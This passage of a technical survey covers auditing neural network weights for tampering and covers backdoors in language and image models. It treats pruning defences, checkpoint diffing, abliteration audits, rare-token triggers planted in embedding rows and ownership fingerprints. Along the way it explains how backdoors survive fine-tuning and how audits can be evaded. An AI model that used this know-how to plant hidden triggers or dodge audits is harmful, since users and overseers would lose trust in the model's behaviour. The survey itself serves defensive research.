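As a remedy, Gao and Gao round at random, with probabilities chosen so that the rounded value is correct on average, and calculate the training loss on the rounded copy. If a weight has moved a quarter of the way to the next bf16 value, it has a 25% chance of being rounded to that value. Random rounding would make checkpoint comparisons harder to interpret, because far more weights would appear to have changed and two exports of the same fp32 weights would differ.

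### What Adam's running average records

Adam's running average of squared gradients avoids the rounding problem, because Adam computes it from the gradients and not from the stored weights. For a weight with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, the average is

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_T = (1-\beta_2)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta_2^{\,T-t}\,g_t^2$$

if it starts at zero. Its memory is about $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps long, which is 20 steps for a decay of 0.95 and 1,000 for 0.999. If the developer starts a new average for each stage, the one saved after reinforcement learning contains nothing from pretraining.

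An exact zero is more informative than a small value, which may belong to a weight that finished learning long ago. With a decay of 0.999, an average of $10^{-12}$ takes about 60,000 steps without gradients to fall below $10^{-38}$, roughly the smallest number that fp32 stores at full precision. With a decay of 0.95, it takes about 1,200 steps. An auditor who finds exact zeros throughout an input embedding row can therefore rule out ordinary gradients over a much longer period than the memory length suggests.

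Researchers also use the average to estimate how important each weight is. The usual measure is the diagonal of the Fisher information, which averages the squared gradients of individual examples. Adam instead averages the gradients over a batch and then squares the result. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1, the Fisher value is 1, but Adam adds 0 to its average. Li and colleagues found the average a good substitute despite such differences. They tested it in six settings where researchers normally use the Fisher information, and included a method without either measure as a baseline. However, a weight's importance to the finished model does not show what happened to it during training.

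The average may also distinguish weights less well after reinforcement learning. *Do We Need Adam?* found that the standard deviation of the average's square root across weights was 22 times higher in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. But the gradients in reinforcement learning were smaller overall, so this doesn't show that they varied less relative to their size.

### What an outside auditor can compare

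Several open models come with some record of their training:

| Record | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from pretraining | Pythia | Movements that cancel out between saves |
| Training text, from which to count tokens | OLMo v1.7 | Neurons and other parts without a token of their own |
| Models before and after a later stage | Tulu 3, Eurus 2 | Updates lost in rounding |
| Checkpoints from within reinforcement learning | EvolLM | Updates lost in rounding |

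*Sparsity Curse* (2026) found in the EvolLM checkpoints that the share of unchanged weights falls as reinforcement learning continues. Adam's running averages of squared gradients are harder to get because ordinary releases leave them out. They aren't needed to run a model, and together with the momentum they add two numbers for every weight.

A single earlier checkpoint can narrow a search for backdoors. If a weight is identical in two checkpoints, it can't cause any difference in their behaviour. An auditor who trusts the earlier model and suspects that someone planted a backdoor afterwards should therefore start with the weights that changed. The unchanged weights may still take part in the backdoor, but only in combination with the changed ones.

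The pattern of changes can also suggest what the later training was for. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) introduces TRACE, which subtracts a trusted base model's weights from those of an unknown fine-tuned model and scores whether the difference looks more like updates from training a model to comply with harmful requests or updates from harmless training. The auditor doesn't need the developer's training records but has to produce reference updates of both kinds.

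Any such comparison depends on the base model being genuine. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) tested an audit for abliteration, an edit that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. The audit still worked when the auditor chose the wrong base, as long as it was a clean relative of the model. It failed on both models tested when the supposed base had also been edited, because the edit then largely disappeared from the difference. The paper recommends using a base whose publisher has signed its hash, a short code computed from the file, rather than one named by whoever uploaded the model. Even with a genuine base, an attacker with access to the weights could train a model to evade the audit.

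An outside auditor without an earlier checkpoint can examine only the finished model. The audit of Rnj-1, for example, did this by replaying gradients on new text.

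## Backdoors in neurons that are silent on clean data

A defender who has only the finished model can still find the neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs and remove them in case they hide a backdoor. In 2018 this worked fairly well on three backdoored recognition systems. Later studies found better ways to identify the neurons behind a backdoor, and several of the signs they use are the opposite of what one would expect of neurons that training barely touched.

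### The spare-capacity argument

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) concluded in *Fine-Pruning* that a network must have spare learning capacity if it can learn a backdoor on top of its normal task. This suggests that backdoors tend to end up in under-trained parts, an idea that rests on four premises. First, changing a part that the model hardly uses barely reduces normal performance. Second, ordinary tests do not exercise that part, so nobody sees what it does. Third, if the new owner fine-tunes the model on clean data (data without the trigger), the part gets little gradient and the backdoor survives. Fourth, an auditor has no expectation of what the part should do, so nothing it does looks wrong.

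| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Changes cost little normal performance | Activity on clean inputs |
| Ordinary tests do not exercise the part | Activity on clean inputs |
| Later fine-tuning sends it little gradient | Training signal during fine-tuning, not during the original training |
| Auditors have no expectation of what it should do | Partly the original training signal |

A neuron that learned to respond to chess notation meets the conditions about performance and testing if the test data contains no chess, even though it had plenty of training. The point about fine-tuning also follows from silence alone in ReLU networks, because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean example gets no gradient for its incoming or outgoing weights, regardless of its earlier training. Only the point about expectations depends much on the original training, because a part that never learned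 anything has no proper function to compare with, although auditors seldom know what a well-trained neuron should do either.

The argument therefore applies mostly to silent neurons, which are not necessarily under-trained. Most first-layer neurons in Wild and Anderson's language model were silent by the end of training, although nearly all had been active at the start. Untrained parts are also not always safe to change, since some image classifiers performed better with frozen random blocks than without them. The same reasoning applies to triggers tied to rare tokens and to seldom-used experts, where a part can be idle because its input is rare.

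### Removing the quietest neurons first

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on three attacks that other researchers had published. A face recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A network that recognised spoken digits output the next digit instead of the correct one when the recording contained a particular noise. The third network misclassified traffic signs with a sticky note on them.

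The researchers ran clean data through each network and recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then removed neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average. Dormant-neuron scores would give the same order, since they only divide these averages by the layer's mean.

Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed were active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, so neither accuracy nor attack success changed. The next ones responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and removing them sharply reduced attack success while accuracy changed little. After that, pruning reached neurons that were necessary for the normal task. Liu and colleagues stopped when accuracy on clean data had dropped by more than 4%. By then, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35%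 for traffic signs.

These results support the view that backdoors use neurons that are quiet on clean data, but not that they use the quietest ones. Attack success collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed. The neurons that were silent on all inputs, which are the best candidates for ones that training left unused, did not contribute to the backdoor.

One likely reason is that a ReLU neuron that also outputs zero on the triggered examples gets no gradient from them, so it can't learn to respond to the trigger unless changes in other layers make it activate. When an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the least trained neurons may therefore be the hardest to use.

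Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker who expects pruning can defeat it, because the same neurons can serve both the backdoor and the normal task.

### Why pruning and fine-tuning worked better together

The final defence, fine-pruning, removes the quiet neurons and then trains the network a little more on clean data. The table compares it with fine-tuning alone.

| System | Attack success before | After fine-tuning only | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after fine-pruning |
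|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Speech | 77% | 44% | 2% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 29% | 84.9% | 87.3% |

Liu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning alone is unreliable because clean data doesn't activate the backdoor neurons, so their gradients are close to zero and their weights hardly change. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, decay shrinks these weights by only half a percent in a thousand steps, which is too slow to help. Fine-pruning first prunes these neurons, then fine-tunes the network to restore the accuracy lost to pruning. If the backdoor instead shares neurons with the normal task, clean data activates those neurons and fine-tuning can change them. Against attacks designed to survive pruning, fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to 0% for faces and speech and to 37% for traffic signs.

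In one of the three cases, the face network, fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely, contrary to the premise that fine-tuning can't affect it. Perhaps the backdoor neurons weren't fully silent on clean faces, or fine-tuning changed the layers around them enough to break the connection.

The 29% success rate that remains for the traffic sign attack is less alarming than it looks, because the attack had no particular target and any misclassification counted as a success. Liu and colleagues calculated the rate from the ratio of accuracy on marked signs to accuracy on clean ones, which implies that the repaired network classified about 62% of the marked signs correctly, up from less than 1%.

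All three were convolutional networks with ReLU, and Liu and colleagues warned that the defence might not work on other designs. They also couldn't rule out a backdoor that survives fine-pruning. They suggested a stronger version, which needs more computation, that adds random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With enough noise, fine-tuning would have to remove the backdoor, because it would amount to training the network from scratch.

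### Neurons that a small change switches on

Clean activation can't distinguish a backdoor neuron from a harmless dead one if both output zero. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used sensitivity instead. They multiplied each neuron's weights $w$ and its bias $b$ (a constant added to the weighted sum) by factors close to 1:

$$h = \sigma\bigl((1+\delta)\,w\cdot x + (1+\xi)\,b\bigr), \qquad |\delta|,\,|\xi| \le \epsilon$$

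Here $x$ is the neuron's input, $\sigma$ the activation function and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed. An optimiser sets $\delta$ and $\xi$ for every neuron to cause as many errors as possible on clean images.

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is 1 and its bias is −1.2, so the total is −0.2 and ReLU gives 0. A relative change of $\epsilon = 0.2$ can raise the sum to 1.2 and the bias to −0.96, so the neuron outputs 0.24. A neuron with the same sum and a bias of −11 would remain silent under any change of that size. Sensitivity can therefore separate silent neurons that are close to firing from those that are not.

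In Wu and Wang's experiments, two backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under perturbations of the same size. They also mostly predicted the attacker's target class, although no image contained the trigger. To repair a network, Wu and Wang gave each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 and adjusted the masks so that the network stayed accurate on clean images under the worst perturbation. They then removed the neurons with the lowest mask values.

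The method needs little data because ResNet-18, the network tested, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. With 500 clean images, the method reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. Fine-pruning, tested the same way, left the average success rate at 21.3% and lowered accuracy by 2 points. Fine-pruning did worst against a trigger blended into the whole image, which still worked 65% of the time.

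### Averages that training leaves behind

Many image classifiers contain a record of how active their neurons were during training. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance, and stores averages of both for later use. Any training images that contained a trigger contributed to these averages.

In 2022, Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, compared the stored averages with fresh ones from clean images. They found that triggered images shift the inputs of a backdoor neuron but hardly change those of other neurons. Treating both sets of values as bell curves, they measured the mismatch for each neuron with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

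$$D = \ln\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac12$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation on clean images, and $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the stored ones. Suppose a neuron's values have a variance of 1, with a mean of 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones. If a tenth of the training images had the trigger, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance 3.25, so the divergence is 0.28. For a neuron that ignores the trigger, it is close to 0.

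On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues removed every neuron whose divergence was more than three standard deviations above its layer's average. Across seven attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 3.2%, and accuracy hardly changed. The method took 0.4 seconds, compared with about 26 for Wu and Wang's, and ten clean images were enough for three of the attacks. It needed more images for an attack that used reflections as its trigger, perhaps because that attack's triggered and clean values are closer together.

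The stored values are averages of activations, not gradients, so they don't show how much a neuron learned. But unlike a gradient log, they come with the finished model. They are also less revealing when the attacker poisons fewer images. In the example above, lowering the poisoning rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the divergence from 0.28 to 0.012. Zheng and colleagues didn't test attacks that change a model's weights directly without poisoning its data. Most language models use types of normalisation that don't store these averages.

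A related method defends malware classifiers against backdoors in which a trigger makes malicious software pass as harmless. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) found that adding the trigger hardly changed activations in a clean classifier, but shifted the activations of the backdoor neurons in a backdoored one, and that this shift grew from layer to layer. Their defence uses clean data to identify suspicious neurons and reverses the sign of those neurons' gradients during fine-tuning. With 1% of the training data, it reduced attack success from 100% to almost 0%.

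### Weights that move when a network unlearns

Unlearning means training in reverse, so that each step raises the loss. In 2024, Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, made backdoored networks unlearn clean images until accuracy was down to about 10%. For each neuron $k$ they added up how far its weights had moved:

$$\mathrm{NWC}_k = \sum_i \bigl\lvert \theta_{k,i}^{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{k,i}^{\text{original}} \bigr\rvert$$

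This is a kind of net movement, measured over the defender's own unlearning run rather than the original training. The neurons that moved most in that run also tended to move most when the networks unlearned triggered images, so a defender can find them without knowing the trigger.

The defence takes the 15% of neurons that changed most and sets the most-changed 70% of their weights to zero. It then fine-tunes the network with a penalty on large gradients. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of eight attacks fell from 97.3% to 2.2%, and average accuracy rose slightly. The defence was less effective when only 1% of the training images were poisoned, possibly because the backdoor neurons' weights changed less noticeably.

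Lin and colleagues also tested how well different scores pick out the neurons whose activation changes most when the trigger is present. Weight change during unlearning did best at every cut-off, ahead of Wu and Wang's masks and the activation on clean data that fine-pruning uses. A neuron's silence on clean data is therefore a usable but weaker sign of a backdoor.

Two other findings are harder to reconcile with the spare-capacity argument. When Lin and colleagues compared backdoored networks with a clean one during clean unlearning, the neurons in the backdoored networks had larger gradients. This compares whole networks, so it doesn't prove that the backdoor neurons themselves had the largest gradients, but one wouldn't expect it if the backdoor lay where clean data produces no gradient. Second, setting the weights to zero stopped one attack completely, but ordinary fine-tuning on clean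 images then brought its success rate back up to 7.6%. With the penalty on large gradients, it rose to only 1.7%. So clean data can change the weights that a backdoor uses and even partly restore the backdoor.

### How far to trust the success rates

*CL-Guard*, a defence published by Xiao, Huang and colleagues in 2026, ranks neurons by how much they contribute to the model's predictions on clean images. It keeps the most important ones, adds neurons of middling importance until the set contains 60% of all neurons, and trains the network to rely on this set. With randomly chosen neurons instead, the network was less accurate and attacks succeeded more often.

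Four of these studies tested fine-pruning and Wu and Wang's method on CIFAR-10 with similar networks but got very different results. The table gives the average attack success that remained after each defense.

| Study | Attacks | Share of data available to the defender | No defence | Fine-pruning | Wu and Wang's method | The study's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 6 | 1% | 97.6% | 21.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
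| Zheng and colleagues | 7 | 1% | 98.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 3.2% |
| Lin and colleagues | 8 | 5% | 97.3% | 54.7% | 36.5% | 2.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 11 | 10% | 97.2% | 23.2% | 81.5% | 2.6% |

Every study found its own method best. This is partly because the attacks differ, and newer ones are often harder to remove, but results also vary for the same method and attack. Wu and Wang's method stopped the simple attack BadNets almost completely in their own test, but in the test by Xiao and colleagues, 86% of the attacks still worked. Against another attack in that comparison, the method left accuracy and attack success exactly the same as with no defence, so it had probably removed nothing that mattered. These defences depend on thresholds, and a setting that works for one network can fail for another.

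In practice, defenders have no triggered inputs for tuning the thresholds, so the low figures in the last column are closer to what a method can achieve under favourable conditions than to what they should expect. On the harder Tiny ImageNet images, CL-Guard still reduced average attack success to 2.1%, but accuracy fell from about 57% to 52.5%.

### Backdoor neurons do not look untouched

Poisoned training examples produce gradients for the neurons that respond to the trigger, so training changes these neurons, and the change can be visible in their weights.

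In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed each filter in turn from backdoored image classifiers and measured how much the loss rose on clean images and on triggered ones. (A filter is the set of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer.) Most filters that served the backdoor had larger weight norms than clean filters that were equally important to the normal task.

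Weight decay would explain why a backdoor filter can have large weights while a filter that training never used should have small ones, even though both are silent on clean data. It shrinks filters that contribute little, but the triggered examples keep pushing up the weights that the backdoor needs. An auditor who looked for small norms, as one does for the embedding rows of absent tokens, would therefore tend to miss the backdoor. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) also reports that backdoor-related neurons tend to have large weights and large gradients.

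Large norms aren't a reliable sign either. Li, Jiang and Yi found that some more advanced attacks leave backdoor filters with small norms, which makes them hard to tell from redundant ones. Their method first makes the network unlearn clean images while weight decay shrinks its clean filters, so that the backdoor filters stand out.

They also found filters that serve both purposes. Removing these raised the loss on both clean and triggered images. Xiao and colleagues, whose defence assumes that backdoors mostly use unimportant neurons, acknowledge that backdoor neurons are often the most active ones on images of the attacker's target class. If the target class is "cat", a backdoor neuron may respond strongly to ordinary cats. An auditor could then mistake it for a quiet neuron when averaging over all classes, or for an important one when testing each class separately.

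### Backdoors in language models

Pruning silent neurons is harder to apply to language models. Most recent ones use SwiGLU, so their neurons almost never output exactly zero, and neurons that look inactive on one sample of text may be needed for other text. In the 66-billion-weight version of OPT, whose neurons can output exactly zero, over 70% of the neurons in some layers never fired on a varied sample of text, so silence alone is hardly a sign of a backdoor.

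In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with up to 70 billion weights and used them to test whether backdoors occupy a smaller part of a model than its general abilities do. They expected pruning to destroy the backdoors before the general abilities. The table shows their results for removing half of a model's attention heads or feed-forward layers, with ability measured by MMLU score.

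| Backdoor | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusing harmful requests | 21% | 7–10% | about 58% | 43–45% |
| Turns answers strongly negative | 46% | about 26% | 58% | about 44% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoors are more concentrated than general ability, but the sentiment backdoors are not. The difference between the refusal backdoors and general ability is smaller than it seems, because random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions already scores 25%. Pruning removed about 40% to 45% of the models' ability above that baseline, compared with 52% to 67% of the refusal backdoors' success and 43% of the sentiment backdoors'. A damaged model may also fail to give a harmful answer because it can no longer write a useful one.

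At 90% pruning, MMLU fell to the level of guessing, but the sentiment backdoors succeeded 61% to 81% of the time, more often than before. Another language model judged whether the answers were negative, so some of the increase may come from how it rated broken text. None of the five pruning methods chose components by their activity on clean data, so the experiment shows how widely the backdoors were spread but doesn't show whether they used neglected neurons.

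*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more targeted defence called DeCNIP. It searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests as harmless, and compares the neurons' average activations with and without these strings. It then scales down the weights of neurons that respond much more strongly when the strings are present or whose output changes sign. On six language models, DeCNIP reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms while changing 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks.

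DeCNIP's rules can't select a neuron whose average output on ordinary requests is exactly zero. A neuron counts as over-active only if that average is positive, and as changing sign only if it is nonzero. The defence works very well despite this limit, which suggests that backdoors in language models depend on neurons that ordinary requests also use.

It is less clear whether the neurons are specific to the backdoor. DeCNIP's search adapts an existing method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's refusals without any backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tested three gradient-based searches, and all of them found general jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger. DeCNIP doesn't need the exact trigger, because fragments of a trigger often work too. In the group's preliminary tests, fragments succeeded on 6% to 70% of harmful requests. But some of the neurons DeCNIP weakens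 may help jailbreaks in general.

A defender who suspects a particular kind of misbehaviour may do better to test possible triggers directly than to look for suspicious neurons. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger on each model and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. The search can't succeed when the trigger is a topic instead of a token, as in their models that respond negatively whenever a certain person comes up. It can also mislead when a model is easy to jailbreak. In one such model, 344 other tokens ranked above the real trigger.

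### Limits on detection in principle

Some backdoors may leave no usable sign, in neglected neurons or anywhere else. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a model with certain learning methods based on random features can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even one with full access to the weights and training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that remain undetectable no matter how much computation the auditor uses.

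These proofs cover specially constructed models, so they don't imply that ordinary poisoned models are undetectable, and the experiments above show that many can be detected. But the proofs do rule out any general test that could certify the absence of backdoors in every model, whether it uses weight statistics, activation frequency or fresh gradients.

A defender can still repair a model without first establishing that it has a backdoor. For example, they can fine-prune any model from an untrusted source and accept a small loss of accuracy. But without the trigger, they can't measure attack success afterwards, so they can't tell whether the repair removed a backdoor, left one in place or was never needed.

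## Rare and unused tokens as backdoor triggers and ownership marks

An embedding row is the clearest case of an isolated component. If the input and output embedding tables are separate, a model uses a token's input row only when that token occurs in the text. Changing the row of a token that never occurs in ordinary text therefore has no effect on the model's behaviour on ordinary text. Attackers can use this to hide backdoors, and developers to mark models as their own.

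### Why an unused row survives fine-tuning

Suppose a model has a hidden behaviour triggered by a rare token, and a user fine-tunes it on data without that token. Write $e$ for the token's input row, $\theta$ for all the other weights, $L_h$ for the loss on the hidden behaviour and $L_f$ for the user's loss. One small step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on the hidden behaviour by about

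$$\Delta L_h \approx -\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_e L_h\cdot\nabla_e L_f \;+\; \nabla_\theta L_h\cdot\nabla_\theta L_f\bigr)$$

The first product is zero because the user's data gives the absent token's row no gradient. The second is usually not zero, so fine-tuning can still change how the rest of the model responds to that row. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) uses the same approximation, without separating out the row, to explain how fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor. *RAFP* (2025), which presents a method for marking models, argues that the total effect is small for rare prompts because gradients from ordinary text seldom align with gradients from those prompts.

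Weight decay still applies to a rare token's embedding row during fine-tuning, but it has little effect in a short run. With a learning rate of 0.00002, a decay of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the row shrinks by 2% and keeps its direction. Many users fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and normally leaves the embedding table frozen, so even the rows of common tokens don't change.

With tied embeddings, an unused token's row gets a gradient at every step, and how far it moves depends on the optimiser. If the token's probability is about $10^{-10}$, the gradient is about that size too, and plain gradient descent would hardly move the row. Adam would normally rescale even a tiny gradient to a full step, but it adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to its denominator, so each step is only about 1% of the learning rate. At a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 10,000 steps in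 a constant direction would move an entry by 0.002, a tenth of a typical value of 0.02. At a probability of $10^{-7}$, the entry would move by about 0.18 and lose its old value. A row's contents may therefore survive training with tied embeddings, but this isn't guaranteed as it is without tying.

### Rare words as triggers in BERT

The early attacks targeted BERT, a 2018 Google model that users commonly fine-tuned to classify text. BERT has tied embeddings, but a classifier replaces the output layer that predicts words, so fine-tuning doesn't update the embeddings of tokens absent from the training data through that layer.

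Kurita and colleagues considered an attacker who publishes an altered BERT and waits for others to fine-tune it. Their triggers were short strings such as "cf", and the attack changed weights throughout the model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, changed only the trigger's embedding row, which is 768 of BERT's roughly 110 million weights. The table shows the results when the attacker knew the user's dataset. Scores are accuracy, except for toxicity and spam, which use F1, a combination of precision and recall.

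| Attack | Task | Fine-tuned afterwards | Attack success | Score of a clean model | Score with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many weights | Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | Yes | 100% | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| Many weights | Toxic comments | Yes | 100% | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| Many weights | Spam | Yes | 57.8% | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| One row | SST-2 | No | 100% | 92.55 | 92.55 |
| One row | Longer film reviews (IMDb) | No | 99.2% | 93.58 | 93.57 |
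| One row | Duplicate questions | No | 100% | 91.41 | 91.38 |
| One row | SST-2 | Yes | 100% | 92.66 | 92.43 |
| One row | IMDb | Yes | 98.8% | 93.40 | 93.47 |

The single-row attack also worked without any data from the task. Yang and colleagues used general text from Wikipedia instead and reached at least 98.6% on three sets of reviews.

When the user trained with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the success of Kurita and colleagues' attack fell from 100% to 63% on sentiment but stayed at 100% on toxicity. A trigger also has less effect in a long text. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) found that attacks on long reviews needed several triggers spread through the text.

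A backdoor trigger doesn't need an under-trained embedding row. "Cf" is rare, but it occurs in the books used to train BERT. Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, as triggers for positive sentiment, and these worked 100% of the time. The trigger only has to be rare in the user's fine-tuning data. A film-review dataset may not contain the word "Nvidia", even if the model learned the name well during pretraining.

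### Ownership marks in large language models

Developers can use the same property to prove that a model is theirs. They plant a backdoor, known as a fingerprint, by training the model to give a secret response to a secret input. If they later suspect that a company is selling a copy, they send the input to its service and check the response.

A rare word alone was a poor fingerprint for larger models. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) trained eleven models to respond to "cf" and then fine-tuned them as a user might. The response survived in 6% of the tests on one model and in none on the other ten. According to the paper, the models had trouble learning the link in the first place, so fine-tuning was not the only cause. In the ten models where "cf" never survived, longer fingerprints stored only in the embedding table survived 40% to 48% of the time. But these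 contained word pieces that also occurred in the users' data, so fine-tuning could change the rows for those pieces.

In *UTF* (2024), Cai, Yu and colleagues used under-trained tokens instead. They found these tokens with Land and Bartolo's output-row indicator, then trained all of the model's weights on one secret input and response made of them, as a fingerprint. All four models tested, each with about seven billion weights, learned the fingerprint. With tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, two of the four did not, which suggests that under-trained tokens are easier to give a new meaning. Llama 2's chat model still gave the secret response after fine-tuning on each of four datasets. They report that the fingerprint also survived in Vicuna and AmberChat, but give no result for Gemma, the only one of the four with tied embeddings.

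Tokens other than the chosen ones could also trigger the fingerprint. When Cai and colleagues tried 500 random strings of 11 to 15 tokens, 5.6% of them produced the secret response in Llama 2 and 2.8% in Vicuna. Searching for the exact input would be hopeless, since even 11 tokens from a list of 640 can form about $7\times10^{30}$ strings. But someone typing random tokens into the Llama 2 model would see the response after about 18 attempts on average.

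In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on different models and got much worse results. The table shows how often each fingerprint survived when they fine-tuned all the weights, averaged over three datasets. "Instructional" is a fingerprint made of garbled text in several languages, and FPEdit is the group's method. The last row gives the perplexity of the secret inputs, which is higher for unnatural text.

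| | UTF | Instructional | FPEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 74% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 81% | 95% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| Perplexity of the inputs | 6,792 | 1,813 | 43 |

Before fine-tuning, UTF's fingerprint worked 89.5% of the time on average across these models, so it must have been present in all four. After LoRA fine-tuning, it disappeared completely from Mistral and GPT-J, although LoRA normally leaves every embedding row unchanged. The rows probably survived, but the rest of the model no longer responded to them in the same way.

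The two groups also disagree about harm. Cai and colleagues found little effect on two benchmarks, while Wang and colleagues found a substantial drop in performance across 20. The wider test is more convincing, although Wang and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method did less damage.

### A fingerprint in a single row

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models*, stored a fingerprint entirely in the input embedding of one token, which their method, PlugAE, usually adds to the vocabulary for this purpose. They then fine-tuned three marked models on program code for 15,000 steps. The embedding's direction did not change (cosine similarity 1.00). The fingerprint worked in 98% of queries to Llama and Llama 2 but only 78% of those to Mistral. The loss in Mistral therefore most likely came from changes elsewhere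 in the model.

PlugAE had no effect on ordinary performance because it changes only one token's embedding row, and ordinary text doesn't contain that token. Training the whole embedding table also changes the rows that ordinary text uses, and *Instructional Fingerprinting* found this even more harmful than training all the weights.

A company that copies the model can also easily remove the fingerprint by replacing the tokenizer or deleting the extra token. Yang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could detect or remove the change.

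### Later methods use well-trained parts

Some newer fingerprints avoid neglected tokens. FPEdit links short, natural phrases to unlikely answers by changing feed-forward weights in a few early layers. The same editing method succeeded 100% of the time with natural phrases but only 7% with garbled inputs. It may therefore be harder, at least with this method, to attach a response to inputs that a model has hardly learned to process. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads its fingerprints across many weights, and nearly all of the encoded bits survived fine-tuning on three datasets.

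Backdoors can depend on well-trained parts too. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights that switch languages when they see a trigger planted during pretraining. They identified the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. The trigger mostly worked through components that the model already used, so searching for idle components would miss much of this backdoor.

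### Testing tokens and filtering inputs

The most direct way to find a single-token trigger is to try every token. Kurita and colleagues inserted each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and plotted how often the word changed the classifier's answer against its frequency. The triggers stood out clearly for sentiment and toxicity but less so for spam, where the attack was weaker. Yang and colleagues recommended a similar test in 2021. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so trying each one in 100 sentences takes three million short runs, which is practical for a small classifier.

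Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten large models, including Gemma models with vocabularies of around 260,000, although Yang, Wu and colleagues argue that the size of modern vocabularies makes such checks hard. Knowing what to look for is harder. A classifier has only a few possible answers, but a language model's hidden response could be any text, and it may appear only when the token accompanies a particular kind of question. Triggers made of several tokens also make an exhaustive search impossible.

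A service can instead filter suspicious inputs without knowing the trigger. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes ONION, a filter that deletes each word in turn and measures how much the perplexity of the remaining text changes. If deleting "cf" makes the perplexity fall sharply, "cf" is suspect. UTF's inputs would be easy to flag, since their average perplexity is over 100 times that of the ordinary instructions Wang and colleagues tested. FPEdit's inputs would pass, since their average of 43 falls between the averages for two sets of ordinary instructions, 26 and 60. A strict filter would also block some legitimate text, such as usernames, code and words from languages the model handles poorly.

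### Comparing and resetting rows

An auditor who has a trusted original can compare file hashes, as Kurita and colleagues recommend, which reveals any alteration but not where it is. Comparing whole models is less useful after fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model can be farther from its original than an unrelated model is. *Instructional Fingerprinting* measured the average distance between Llama 2's weights and those of other models, and found distances of 0.7 to 189 for models descended from Llama 2 and 115 to 145 for unrelated models.

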